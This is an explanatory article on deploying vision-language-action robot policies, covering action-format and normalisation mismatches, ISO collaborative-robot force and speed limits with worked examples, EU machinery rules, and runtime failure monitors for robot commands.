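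The amount of drift is a poor predictor of how much harm it does. On LIBERO-Goal, the mixture's statistics caused less average drift than the Spatial suite's (0.132 versus 0.152), but fewer replays succeeded. With the mixture, only 0.3% of the sampled actions drifted by more than 0.20, so a safety threshold of 0.20 would have passed nearly all of them. Tai uses that figure only for reporting. Even among replays with an average drift below 0.05, 29% failed. Requiring an exact match seems safer than looking for an acceptable amount of drift.

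These tests replayed demonstrations in simulation. In a closed-loop run, a policy receives new images and responds to them, so it might correct a gripper that had gone too far, or it might reach positions unlike any in its training data and do worse. Tai chose replays to rule out poor perception or a weak model as the cause of a failure, but replays cannot show how often a working robot would fail.

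Hong and colleagues compared five ways of choosing statistics while training π0.5 on one task after another, and they ran the policies on real arms. In one method, they trained on each task with its own statistics but ran every task with the first task's statistics. They list this kind of mismatch among the causes of severe failures.

### Conventions that the numbers do not reveal

Live policies in simulation also fail when other conventions are wrong. In *vla-eval*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) reproduced published results for six VLA codebases and recorded the problems they encountered. Confusing absolute with delta commands reduced success to 0%. Both are valid lists of seven numbers, and Choi and colleagues could not distinguish them using the data alone.

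Even within one project, the seven numbers can mean different things. Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *One View, One Action*, used these formats for their simulated platforms and a real Franka arm:

| Platform | Position (3 numbers) | Rotation (3 numbers) | Gripper (1 number) | Starting point for changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO and MimicGen | increment, in the controller's own scale | increment as a rotation vector | the simulator's own command | separate increment at each step |
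| VLABench | offset to a target | differences between three Euler angles | the simulator's own command | pose at the start of the chunk |
| Franka arm | offset to a target | relative rotation vector | 0 fully open, 1 fully closed | pose at the start of the chunk |

A rotation vector points along the axis of a turn, and its length is the angle. Euler angles describe an orientation as three turns in a fixed order. VLABench subtracts one orientation's Euler angles from another's, one by one. The result is generally not a rotation vector, so software that treated one format as the other would turn the gripper incorrectly.

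All three rows use the robot's base as the reference frame, but other frames are possible. The example row in the first section begins with the movement (12, −4, −20), in millimetres, which becomes (−4, −12, −20) in a frame rotated a quarter turn about the vertical axis. Liu, Zhai and colleagues trained a model to predict each movement in its cameras' frames as well as the base frame, and the frame of a wrist camera moves with the arm. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), which pooled datasets from many robots, left their frames unaligned and allowed action values to represent absolute or relative positions or velocities. The researchers warned that the same action vector could produce very different motions on different robots.

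A controller may use different axes for different kinds of control. According to robosuite's *Composite Controllers*, documentation for the software LIBERO is built on, one gripper-pose controller turns the gripper about the room's axes, while another turns it about the gripper's own axes. The same command produces the same rotation in both only when the two sets of axes line up.

A rotation written as a quaternion, a set of four numbers, can be misread because some datasets put the real component w last and others put it first. The quaternion (0, 0, 0, 1) means no rotation if w is last, but half a turn about the vertical axis if w is first. *PrimeSim* (2026) converts the rotations in its collection of datasets to the order with w last. *XPolicyLab* (2026), which offers a common format for testing robot policies, puts w first. Each standard reduces confusion among its own users, but anyone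 who combines the two has to reorder the numbers.

A turn of 200 degrees about an axis gives the same orientation as a turn of 160 degrees the other way, but the numbers differ. Choi and colleagues' first conversion code always chose the shorter turn, while a later version of OpenVLA expected the original form. This mismatch reduced the success rate from 97% to 83% on LIBERO-Goal and from 95% to 56% on LIBERO-Long.

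*robot utils*, a file of evaluation code for OpenVLA, converts between two opposite gripper conventions. The data loader uses 0 for closed and 1 for open, while some simulators use −1 for open and +1 for closed. The code first rescales the value to between −1 and 1, then reverses its sign. Without the sign reversal, the gripper would open when it should close.

The starting point of a delta matters more when the model outputs a chunk. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng et al., 2026) distinguishes step-wise changes, measured from the previous predicted pose, from chunk-wise changes, measured from the pose at the start of the chunk. Suppose a model outputs chunk-wise changes of 2, 4 and 6 millimetres to move the gripper steadily forward. Software that reads these values as step-wise adds them up and moves the gripper 12 millimetres instead of 6.

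Errors add up in the same way. Feng and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, decoding step-wise changes multiplies the overall prediction error in a chunk of k steps by about (2k + 1)/π, which is about 10 for a 16-step chunk and 32 for a 50-step chunk. Decoding chunk-wise changes does not amplify the error. Chunk-wise policies also did better on all three real-robot tasks in the comparison, by 10% or more on average.

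*Same Label, Different Interface* (2026) describes nine parts between a policy's output and the motor torque, including a filter on past actions, the feedback rule, the time between commands and the torque limits. A label such as "position control" usually identifies only the kind of target or feedback, so it leaves most of these parts unstated.

### Is this only a configuration error?

Tai argues that the choice of statistics partly determines which policy the robot runs. An engineer could object that the policy was fine and somebody loaded the wrong file, but Tai replies that a configuration error normally means a departure from a fixed policy. An engineer can also calculate how the choice of statistics changes the commands before anything fails.

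The name matters less than what a safety test covers. If a developer tests a set of weights with one set of statistics and a customer runs the same weights with another, nobody has tested the customer's policy. But the objection is right that the remedy is ordinary software practice. The software records the settings, compares them at start-up, and does not run if they differ.

Severe mismatches may also be easier to catch, since someone will probably notice a robot that fails every attempt. Smaller ones can make the model look slightly weaker than it is. Choi and colleagues found that OpenVLA's evaluation code crops the camera image in a way not described in its paper, and that leaving out the crop lowers performance by about three percentage points.

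ExecSpec works only if someone knows which statistics are correct. If the record is missing or names the wrong file, the check has no reliable reference. It also covers only the statistics, so it would pass a deployment with a reversed gripper or the wrong coordinate frame.

### What a deployment record has to list

Tai's minimum record identifies the weights and the statistics file by hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. It also gives the statistics key, which coordinates the software rescales, the number of coordinates, the gripper convention, whether commands are absolute or relative, the control rate and how long each action lasts. For models that use tokens or chunks, Tai adds the decoding rule, how the robot executes chunks, the image processing, the camera orientation and the robot-state inputs. Recording the robot-state inputs is important because one model's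 success on LIBERO fell from 97.8% to 42% when Choi and colleagues took the robot's state from the wrong source.

Tai's list does not name the reference frame or the rotation format. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot datasets, asks for coordinate conventions, calibration and controller modes, and *Physical AI* adds units, timestamps and latency. The output side of a record for a simulated arm might look like this invented example, which borrows several of robosuite's settings:

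| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Weights | file name and hash |
| Statistics | LIBERO-Goal, with hash; 1st and 99th percentiles; scale −1 to 1; gripper not rescaled |
| Command | change from the gripper's current pose |
| Axes | room axes for position and rotation |
| Rotation format | rotation vector |
| Gripper | −1 opens, +1 closes |
| Controller scaling | clip to ±1, then multiply by 0.05 m or 0.5 rad |
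| Timing | 20 commands a second; model predicts 10, robot executes 5 |
| Controller gains | stiffness setting 150, fixed damping |

If nobody recorded the conventions, engineers can sometimes recover them by experiment. *Was the Model Given the Right Action?* (2026) does this for navigation world models, networks that predict what a moving robot will see. The researchers feed simple paths into the software that encodes the robot's actions and examine the output numbers. A stationary path reveals any constant offset, straight movements reveal which number belongs to which axis, and turns reveal the reference frame and the heading convention. The method can identify only conventions that the test paths exercise, so paths without a turn may leave the heading convention unknown.

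## What do robot safety limits measure, and why does a command not show whether they are met?

Safety standards limit a robot's speed, its distance from people, and the force and pressure it exerts on each part of a person's body. With a complete deployment record, an engineer can convert a model's output into millimetres, radians and commands per second, but to check a command against the safety limits, the engineer also needs facts about the arm, the object in the gripper and the person nearby. The model does not output these facts.

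### Speed, distance, force and pressure

ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the firms that set up a robot for a particular job. In 2016 ISO added ISO/TS 15066, a document with the first detailed limits for robots that work alongside people. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 with the 2011 edition and finds that Part 2 now includes most of ISO/TS 15066.

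The 2025 edition also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". An application includes the workpieces and the task program as well as the arm, so the same arm may be acceptable for handing over foam blocks but not sheet metal. VLA models fit this approach poorly because a new sentence can give the robot a new task and a new object without changing its hardware or weights. For example, an integrator's assessment of "put the cup on the plate" does not cover "pass me the scissors".

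The simplest limit is on speed, which may not exceed 250 millimetres per second in reduced-speed operation. The same speed limit is one of the criteria for Class I, a new category for robots with a moving mass of up to 10 kilograms and a force of up to 50 newtons. The safety functions of Class I robots are allowed to be less reliable than those of larger robots.

Another method, speed and separation monitoring, lets a robot move faster while people are far away but requires it to stop before anyone can reach it. In simplified form, without the margins for measurement error, the minimum distance is

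S = v_p (t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s

where v_p is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, t_r the time the system takes to react, t_s the time the robot takes to stop, and d_s its braking distance. Suppose a person walks at 1.5 metres per second towards a robot moving at 0.5. If the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the robot brakes steadily to a halt in 0.3, the minimum distance is about 0.73 metres. Now suppose that only the VLA model can notice the person and that, like Chen and colleagues' humanoid, it finishes each 1.6-second chunk before it receives a new image. The reaction time could reach 1.7 seconds, and the distance grows to about 3.9 metres.

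A robot's braking distance depends on its load and reach as well as its speed. Hartmann and colleagues note that some manufacturers must measure stopping at 33%, 66% and 100% of the robot's maximum speed, load and reach. The same command can therefore require different separation distances when the arm is holding a heavy object at full stretch and when it is empty and folded.

Power and force limiting, the method that permits contact, relies on limits for 29 body regions. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces these limits largely to a study at the University of Mainz, which measured the force and pressure at which 100 healthy adults began to feel pain. The limits are based on pain, which usually takes less force than injury. For contacts shorter than half a second, the standard allows at least twice the force allowed for sustained contact, except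 on the face, skull and forehead. Integrators must measure the contact forces and pressures in the finished application.

Both parts of ISO 10218 are for industrial settings. Part 1 (ISO, *Robotics*, 2025) excludes household robots and service robots that the public can approach, so it would not cover a VLA-controlled robot that tidies a home.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot can measure a contact force only after it has touched someone, so it needs a maximum speed before contact to stay within the limit. Zanella and colleagues derive this speed by modeling the robot as a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part as a mass m_H at rest, and the soft tissue between them as a spring of stiffness k. Both masses are effective masses, meaning the inertia that resists a push along the line of impact. The standard gives a standing person's thigh an effective mass of 75 kilograms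 because the thigh cannot easily recoil without the rest of the body.

The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, v*. Momentum stays the same, so

m_R v = (m_R + m_H) v*

The kinetic energy was ½ m_R v² before contact and is ½ (m_R + m_H) v*² at this moment. The difference has gone into the spring:

E = ½ μ v², with μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

The quantity μ, the reduced mass, is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring under a force F stores an energy of F²/2k. If F reaches the limit F_max, then

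½ μ v_max² = F_max² / 2k

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

The force peaks when the spring is most compressed. Whether the robot bounces off afterwards makes no difference to the limit.

Consider a Franka arm with no gripper or load, touching a face. The standard estimates an arm's effective mass as half of its moving mass plus the load, which Zanella and colleagues calculate as 5.545 kilograms for this arm. For the face, Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list a force limit of 65 newtons, a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 4.4 kilograms. Then

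μ = (5.545 × 4.4) / (5.545 + 4.4) = 2.45 kg

v_max = 65 / √(2.45 × 75,000) = 0.15 m/s

At this speed, the tissue absorbs about 0.028 joules, roughly the energy of a three-gram coin that has fallen one metre.

If the person's head is against a wall, it cannot recoil, and all of the arm's kinetic energy can go into the tissue. m_R therefore replaces μ in the formula, and the limit falls to 0.10 metres per second. The standard lowers the force limit for most body regions when someone could be trapped, but it still uses the formula for a body part that can move. Zanella and colleagues argue that using that formula may underestimate the danger.

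The same calculation gives very different limits for other body regions. The table below gives force limits for sustained contact. The speeds for a free chest or hand are calculated from twice that force, because the contact is brief.

| Body region | Force limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Speed limit if free to recoil | Speed limit if trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.15 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
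| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.80 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| Hand or fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.39 m/s | 0.22 m/s |

A hand in the air can recoil easily, so the arm may approach it about six times as fast as it may approach a hand resting on a table.

The formula is only an approximation. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) measured the speeds at which two robot arms stayed within the force limits. The formula was too cautious for one position of a KUKA arm, where it allowed 0.16 metres per second but the measured safe speeds ranged from 0.25 to 0.45, depending on how the arm stopped and whether it had a soft cover. It left no margin for one position of a UR10e arm, where it allowed 0.26 metres per second and the lowest measured safe speed was 0.25.

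Part of the error comes from using a single effective mass for the whole arm, when the real value varies with the arm's posture and the direction of impact. When Zanella and colleagues calculated it for postures across the Franka's workspace, the average speed limit for the face rose from 0.15 to about 0.22 metres per second. In postures where the real mass is larger than the standard's estimate, however, the formula gives a speed limit that is too high.

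### One command, several speeds and forces

Suppose a VLA model commands the gripper to move 30 millimetres forward, ten times a second. If the controller follows the commands accurately, the gripper moves at 0.3 metres per second. That is twice the limit for a face and too fast for a hand resting on a table, but well within the limit for a chest. The speed in the formula is relative to the person, so if someone leans towards the gripper at 0.2 metres per second, the collision speed is 0.5 metres per second.

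If something blocks the arm, the same command produces a force instead of a speed. With a spring-like controller of stiffness 1,000 newtons per metre, a target 30 millimetres beyond the obstacle makes the arm push with 30 newtons, less than half the limit for contact with a face.

The force stays near 30 newtons if each change starts from the gripper's actual position, but it builds up if each change starts from the previous target:

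| Commands since the arm was blocked | Distance to target | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 mm | 30 N |
| 2 | 60 mm | 60 N |
| 3 | 90 mm | 90 N |
| 5 | 150 mm | 150 N |
| 10 | 300 mm | 300 N |

The third command exceeds the limit for the face, and the fifth exceeds the sustained limit for the hand. Many controllers cap the force before it reaches 300 newtons, but the model's output includes neither the cap nor the stiffness. These figures are for steady pushing. The first impact adds a force that depends on the arm's speed and effective mass.

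An engineer who wanted to check this command before the arm moved would need to find the missing quantities elsewhere:

| Quantity | Where to find it |
|---|---|
| Effective mass of the arm | joint angles and a model of the arm's masses |
| Weight of the held object | a scale, or the torque in the joints |
| Contact area | the shape of the gripper and the object |
| Stiffness and force cap | controller settings |
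| Person's position and speed | a laser scanner or cameras |
| Body part at risk | cameras, or a worst-case assumption |
| Surfaces that could trap someone | the layout of the workplace |

Some of the quantities that determine a robot's speed limit change during a task. Picking up a two-kilogram object lowers the speed limit for a trapped hand from 0.22 to 0.19 metres per second. The arm's effective mass can also depend on software. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi designed a controller that makes the arm respond to a push as if it were lighter, so it can move faster within the same safety limits. A model's output would look the same with or without that controller.

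Many factories avoid the problem by assuming the worst case. If no sensor tracks people, the integrator can limit the Franka to 0.10 metres per second everywhere, on the assumption that it might trap someone's face. Zanella and colleagues calculate that the robot could move more than ten times as fast if the system had confirmed that it could only hit a body part that was free to recoil, such as an arm or torso.

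### Knives, liquids and other hazards of meaning

A robot can meet every limit on speed, distance and force and still do something dangerous. It might carry an open cup of water over a laptop, put a metal bowl in a microwave or leave a knife where a child can reach it. The danger in these cases comes from what an object is, what is near it, or what will happen to it later.

If a robot holding a cup slowly rotates its gripper by 90 degrees, the motion is harmless when the cup is empty or over a sink, but it destroys a laptop when the cup is full and the laptop is underneath. This happens even though the robot touches nobody and can move as slowly as an engineer likes. The seven numbers of the command are the same in all three cases.

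The force limits partly cover knives. Zanella and colleagues explain that the standard's force values assume a contact area of about one square centimetre, and that the permitted speed falls in proportion to the area. If the tip of a blade touches the face over one square millimetre, a hundredth of the assumed area, the force limit falls from 65 newtons to 0.65, and the Franka's speed limit falls from 0.15 metres per second to 1.5 millimetres per second. In practice, this means the robot must not touch anyone with the knife. But the calculation needs the contact area, so it works only if something in the system has recognised the object as a knife. It also does not cover whether the robot should have picked up the knife, or whether it should offer the person the handle first.

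In a conventional installation, the risk assessment covers such hazards. An integrator who knows that the robot will cut cardboard, for example, fits a guard around the blade. A VLA robot that accepts any instruction may encounter objects and combinations that nobody assessed. One response, used by Google DeepMind, is to have a separate reasoning model judge a task's meaning. Integrators can also restrict the instructions and objects, but this gives up some of the flexibility that made the VLA model attractive.

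### When cutting the power is not a safe stop

On many factory arms, an emergency stop cuts the power to the motors and brakes hold the joints still. A two-legged robot may fall over if its power is cut. If a 60-kilogram robot falls and its centre of mass drops by half a metre, the fall releases about 290 joules, roughly ten thousand times the energy the tissue absorbs in the face example. Only part of this energy would reach someone standing underneath, but even a small fraction would far exceed the limit.

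ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay balanced. According to its summary, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers legged and wheeled machines in workplaces closed to the public. It deals only with the robot, and a second part will deal with applications. The draft excludes loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as acids and molten metal, so it leaves out some of the clearest cases in which the danger depends on what the robot is handling. In June 2026 the standard was still a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements could change. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a European version that began in January 2026.

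According to BSI, the British standards body, the new standard would fill a gap left by three existing ones. ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482, another robot safety standard, does not cover industrial settings.

Manufacturers have designed their own safe responses. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Digit 5, which the American company Agility Robotics introduced in September 2026. When its sensors detect a person, the robot moves away, stops or sits down. Sitting makes a fall less likely, but the robot needs working motors, sensors and balance control to sit down. An engineer must therefore show that the balance software keeps working in an emergency, whereas a factory arm with brakes can stop without it.

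China has moved faster to set standards for humanoids, and its first six national standards take effect on 1 April 2027. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports a recommended maximum walking speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, about half of an adult's strolling pace. If a robot walking at that speed also reaches forward at 0.3 metres per second, its hand moves at 0.8 metres per second relative to the room, about five times the Franka's limit for a face. A humanoid's arm has a different effective mass, so its limit would differ.

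### What EU law requires from January 2027

Standards describe how to make a robot safe, while the law sets the duties of manufacturers who sell one. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), has specific rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work.

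The control system of such a machine must not make it act outside its defined task and movement space. A controller can compare the gripper's coordinates with the boundaries of the movement space, but a task usually has no coordinates to compare. If the task is to clear plates from a table, the gripper's coordinates do not show whether it is holding a plate or somebody's phone.

It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. If software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. This duty covers the safety system, but not necessarily every action chunk from the VLA model.

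Under the rules for machinery in general, neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings of a safety function in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. For example, a policy that continues to train at a customer's site would not be allowed to raise its own speed limit. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. Replacing the file of normalisation statistics would arguably count as such a change.

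The rules on stopping allow for robots that have to balance. After a normal stop, a machine must cut the energy to its motors, but it may keep them on if it needs power for operational reasons and it monitors and maintains the stop. An emergency stop must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and a falling humanoid would be such a risk.

The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so it is less clear which VLA models the term covers. It could apply only to machines that keep learning after their sale, which would exclude a model with fixed weights, or to any behaviour that a machine acquired through learning. The answer affects the cost of approval, because the European Parliament's summary lists safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning among six categories of machinery that need assessment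 by an outside body. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep safety functions in conventional software and use the VLA model only to choose movements.

The regulation also requires a self-evolving machine, where relevant, to communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, including "what it is going to do and why". A chunk of 50 rows of joint angles would not meet that requirement for most operators. However, if the state of the art makes some of the regulation's objectives impossible to meet, the manufacturer must design the machine to come as close to them as possible.

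## Can a bad action be recognised from the commands alone?

Commands might show that something is going wrong, even though they do not show whether a robot will meet its safety limits. For example, an arm that shakes back and forth above a cup is probably not about to pick it up. A program can detect the shaking from the commands, without a camera or access to the network's weights.

### Limits on position and speed

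The simplest monitor compares each command with a permitted range and with the previous command. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) points out that OpenVLA's deployment script sends the model's output to the robot without even this check. Gupta's tool, SafeContract, stores a minimum and maximum value for each joint and a largest permitted change per step. It logs every violation, can also bring the command back to the limit, and takes about 13 microseconds per check.

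A range check catches gross errors, such as a target below the table top or a sudden jump after software loads another robot's statistics. It misses any bad command inside the permitted range. In one of Tai's tests with the wrong statistics, small errors in each command made nearly every replay fail, although a range check would have passed most of those commands.

### Reversals, jerk and speed violations

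Gupta also tested whether patterns in the commands predict failure, using three policies in simulation. VQ-BeT picks movements from a learned codebook. Diffusion Policy turns random noise into a motion step by step, much like flow matching. ACT outputs chunks of continuous values. VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy pushed a T-shaped block onto a target outline, while ACT passed a cube between two arms with 14 joints in total. The study covers 200 episodes each for VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy and 50 for ACT. The prediction scores come from 250 of these 450 episodes.

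Three of the signals need definitions. A velocity violation is a change between consecutive commands that exceeds a set limit. A direction reversal happens when a joint that was moving one way starts to move the other way. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which software can estimate by taking differences between commands three times over. Two invented motions show how the signals differ:

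| | Steady motion | Oscillating motion |
|---|---|---|
| Positions (mm) | 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 | 10, 12, 10, 12, 10 |
| Changes | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, −2, 2, −2 |
| Largest change | 2 | 2 |
| Reversals | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Third differences | 0, 0 | 8, −8 |

A speed limit treats the two motions alike, whereas reversals and jerk separate them.

Gupta scored each signal by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode gets a higher value than a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

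| Signal | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction reversals | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Velocity violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Only reversals predicted failure well for all three policies. Jerk predicted failure well only for VQ-BeT, whose output jumps between codebook entries. Diffusion Policy tends to fail smoothly, by stalling. Its successful episodes had slightly more velocity violations than its failed ones, which Gupta attributes to larger and more confident movements.

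Gupta concludes that counting velocity violations gives no useful signal of failure. However, failure here means that the robot did not complete its task, not that it endangered anyone. A speed limit reduces the force of a collision even if exceeding it does not predict task failure. Gupta also calculated the signals over whole episodes. A policy that has dropped the cube may jitter until time runs out, so some of the reversals probably came after the failure, too late to predict it.

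Gupta calls the three policies VLA architectures, but none of them takes a language instruction. The study does not test whether the results transfer to models such as OpenVLA or π0.

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests two action signals on OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 and GR00T: the overall size of the numbers in a chunk and the disagreement between consecutive chunks. If a model predicts ten actions and the robot executes five before the next prediction, the last five actions of the old chunk and the first five of the new one cover the same moments. A large difference between these overlapping predictions means that the policy keeps changing its plan. A small network converts both signals into a probability of failure.

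Using only the first quarter of each simulated run, this monitor reached AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.76 on tasks that were not in its training data. It had trained only in simulation, on a different robot, and when tested on a real humanoid it judged 6 of 12 runs correctly in one task and 5 of 12 in another, which is about chance level.

The monitor also receives the elapsed time and an encoding of the task description, so it does not rely on the commands alone. For GR00T, removing the description lowered the average AUROC over five kinds of task from 0.77 to 0.67. In four of the five, giving the monitor a description of an unrelated task produced worse results than giving it none. Large corrections may be normal when a robot opens a drawer but a bad sign when it operates a coffee machine.

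### Setting the alarm threshold

Raising an alarm from a score requires a threshold, and a guessed threshold can be badly wrong. Gupta found that a commonly used speed limit cut back a significant share of the actions in expert demonstrations. Conformal calibration instead sets the threshold from recorded runs.

Suppose an engineer has 19 successful runs, takes the highest score from each and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. To keep false alarms to 10%, the engineer uses the 18th score as the threshold. If a new successful run comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 possible ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2 in 20. With n runs and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score with rank

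⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The argument makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

SafeContract applies the same idea to the permitted range of each command. Gupta aimed to cover 95% of demonstration data, and the resulting ranges covered 97.9% of the held-out test data. They were 25% narrower than the ranges given by a common rule based on four standard deviations. When SafeContract enforced its limits, the success rate fell from 58% to 57% for Diffusion Policy, from 56.5% to 54.5% for VQ-BeT and from 62% to 56% for ACT. None of these differences is statistically significant, but 50 episodes per condition are too few to rule out a real loss for ACT.

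The guarantee no longer holds when new runs differ systematically from the calibration runs, for example because of new lighting, unfamiliar objects or reworded instructions. Strictly speaking, switching from demonstrations to a policy also invalidates it, because a policy's mistakes can take the arm to places that no demonstrator visited. SafeContract's 95% figure therefore applies to further demonstrations, and engineers would need to check it again on the policy's own runs.

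A calibrated threshold also does not guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch, since a monitor that never raises an alarm would still meet the guarantee on false alarms.

### Monitors that read more than the commands

A model that outputs tokens also assigns each one a probability, but these probabilities are a weak measure of confidence. *SAFE* (2025) compares failure detectors on simulated tasks that were not used to train them. Four measures based on raw token probabilities had average AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.62.

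In *Enabling VLA Action Self-Verification via VLM Token Probability Bucketing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model so that its token probabilities could be used to choose between motions. Their method, TokenPB, builds on token co-training, but uses the language model's token predictions while the robot is running. A flow-matching expert generates 16 action chunks from different starting noise, software converts each chunk to tokens, and the language model calculates the tokens' average log-probability given the image and instruction. The robot executes the chunk with the highest average.

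TokenPB raised average success by 2.7 percentage points on LIBERO and 17.1 points on real robots, compared with generating a single chunk. The gain was 16.4 points with unfamiliar instructions and object arrangements. Successful runs also had higher scores than failed ones. However, the score measures how common an action was in the demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it favours frequent actions over better ones and means little for kinds of action missing from the demonstrations. TokenPB also only picks the best of 16 chunks, all of which could be bad.

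*SAFE* proposes a detector, also called SAFE, that reads the numbers inside the model just before they become actions. A small network learns from successful and failed runs to convert these internal features into a failure score. Whatever the features represent, using them helped. The average AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best measure of disagreement between chunks. SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step, but it needs access to the model's internals, which a company may not provide.

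*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati et al., 2026) tested SAFE on a real arm under conditions unlike its calibration data, with clutter, new objects and different lighting. When the arm ran π0, SAFE had an F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, of 0.41. A rule that always predicts failure scored 0.73 because more than half of the runs failed. That rule would be useless in practice because it would stop every run, but SAFE's low score shows how much a detector's performance can drop when conditions change. Adding altered scenes and reworded instructions to SAFE's training and calibration data raised its score to 0.54. With π0-FAST, the same change raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81.

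Another approach, used by Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, is to measure how unfamiliar the robot's observations are. They use two networks. One has fixed random weights and converts image features into arbitrary numbers. The other learns to reproduce those numbers on successful runs, so its errors grow when the images are unfamiliar. Because a policy can often cope with a new scene, their system, FIPER, raises an alarm only if the policy's actions are also uncertain. It measures this uncertainty by generating many action chunks for the same image and checking whether the predicted gripper positions cluster or scatter. Two tight clusters, for example to the left and right of an obstacle, count as fairly certain.

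Over three simulated and two real tasks, FIPER caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs. When either sign alone could trigger an alarm, it caught every failure but flagged 95% of successes. These figures use a type of threshold that the conformal guarantee does not cover. With a type that is covered, FIPER caught 72% of failures and flagged 16% of successes. The 16% is still above the 1% to 10% that Römer and colleagues aimed for, presumably because the tests included altered scenes. Each policy performed a single task, and Römer and colleagues leave VLA models to future work.

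Römer and colleagues found mixed evidence on how much can be learned from the commands. At single moments, failure changed the action score less than the observation score. But when they combined scores over time, the action score was more accurate, at 0.74 against 0.67 for the observation score, where 0.5 is chance.

In *Pre-VLA*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that reads the image, the instruction, the robot's state and the proposed action chunk before the robot moves. If the verifier rejects a chunk, the model generates another, up to five in total. On a test set of labelled chunks, it passed 2% of the bad ones and rejected 4.9% of the good ones, with an F1 score of 0.83. On LIBERO, average success rose from 30.8% to 37.6%. Picking a chunk at random from several candidates brought no consistent gain, so the improvement came from the verifier's selection.

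The 2% figure mostly measures agreement with another network, because the labels came from that network's estimates of whether each chunk improved the robot's prospects. The verifier passed 52% of the chunks in failed runs, compared with 84% in successful runs. If it rejects all five candidates, the robot still executes the one with the highest predicted value. Each check takes 184 milliseconds, more than twice as long as π0 takes to generate a chunk.

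*ReAP* (2026) also predicts the risk of a proposed chunk from the image and the action together. Its training data record only whether each run succeeded, so the target risk for a failed run rises from 0 at the first frame to 1 at the last. This avoids having to mark when each failure began, but a run that went wrong at the start gets the same labels as one that went wrong near the end.

### A smooth motion towards the wrong object

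A red cup is on the left of a table and a blue cup is on the right. A robot arm reaches smoothly to the left and picks up the red cup. This is correct if the instruction was "pick up the red cup" and wrong if it was "pick up the blue cup". The commands can be identical in both cases, so a monitor that reads only the commands must classify both the same way and will get one wrong. More training data would not fix this. The monitor needs both the instruction and the image, because the same instruction would require a different movement if the cups swapped places.

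Vision-language-action models often move well but pursue the wrong goal. *Learning to Move Before Learning to Do* (2026) attributes about 75% of the failures in its tests on a real arm to flawless movements with the wrong goal, such as a smooth grasp of a distractor. In *RoboSemanticBench* (2026), a robot has to pick up the block that shows the right answer to a question. In the mathematics tasks, one model had chosen the wrong block in 96% of the failed trials in which it grasped a block. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) describes stable, collision-free grasps of objects that looked similar to the target.

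The wrong motion may be a familiar one. According to *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), altered instructions in LIBERO-Goal led a policy to perform other behaviours from its demonstrations, which a monitor that looks for unfamiliar motion would miss. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) combined chunk disagreement with a measure of unfamiliar internal features, but warn that their detector can miss a robot that confidently ignores its instruction.

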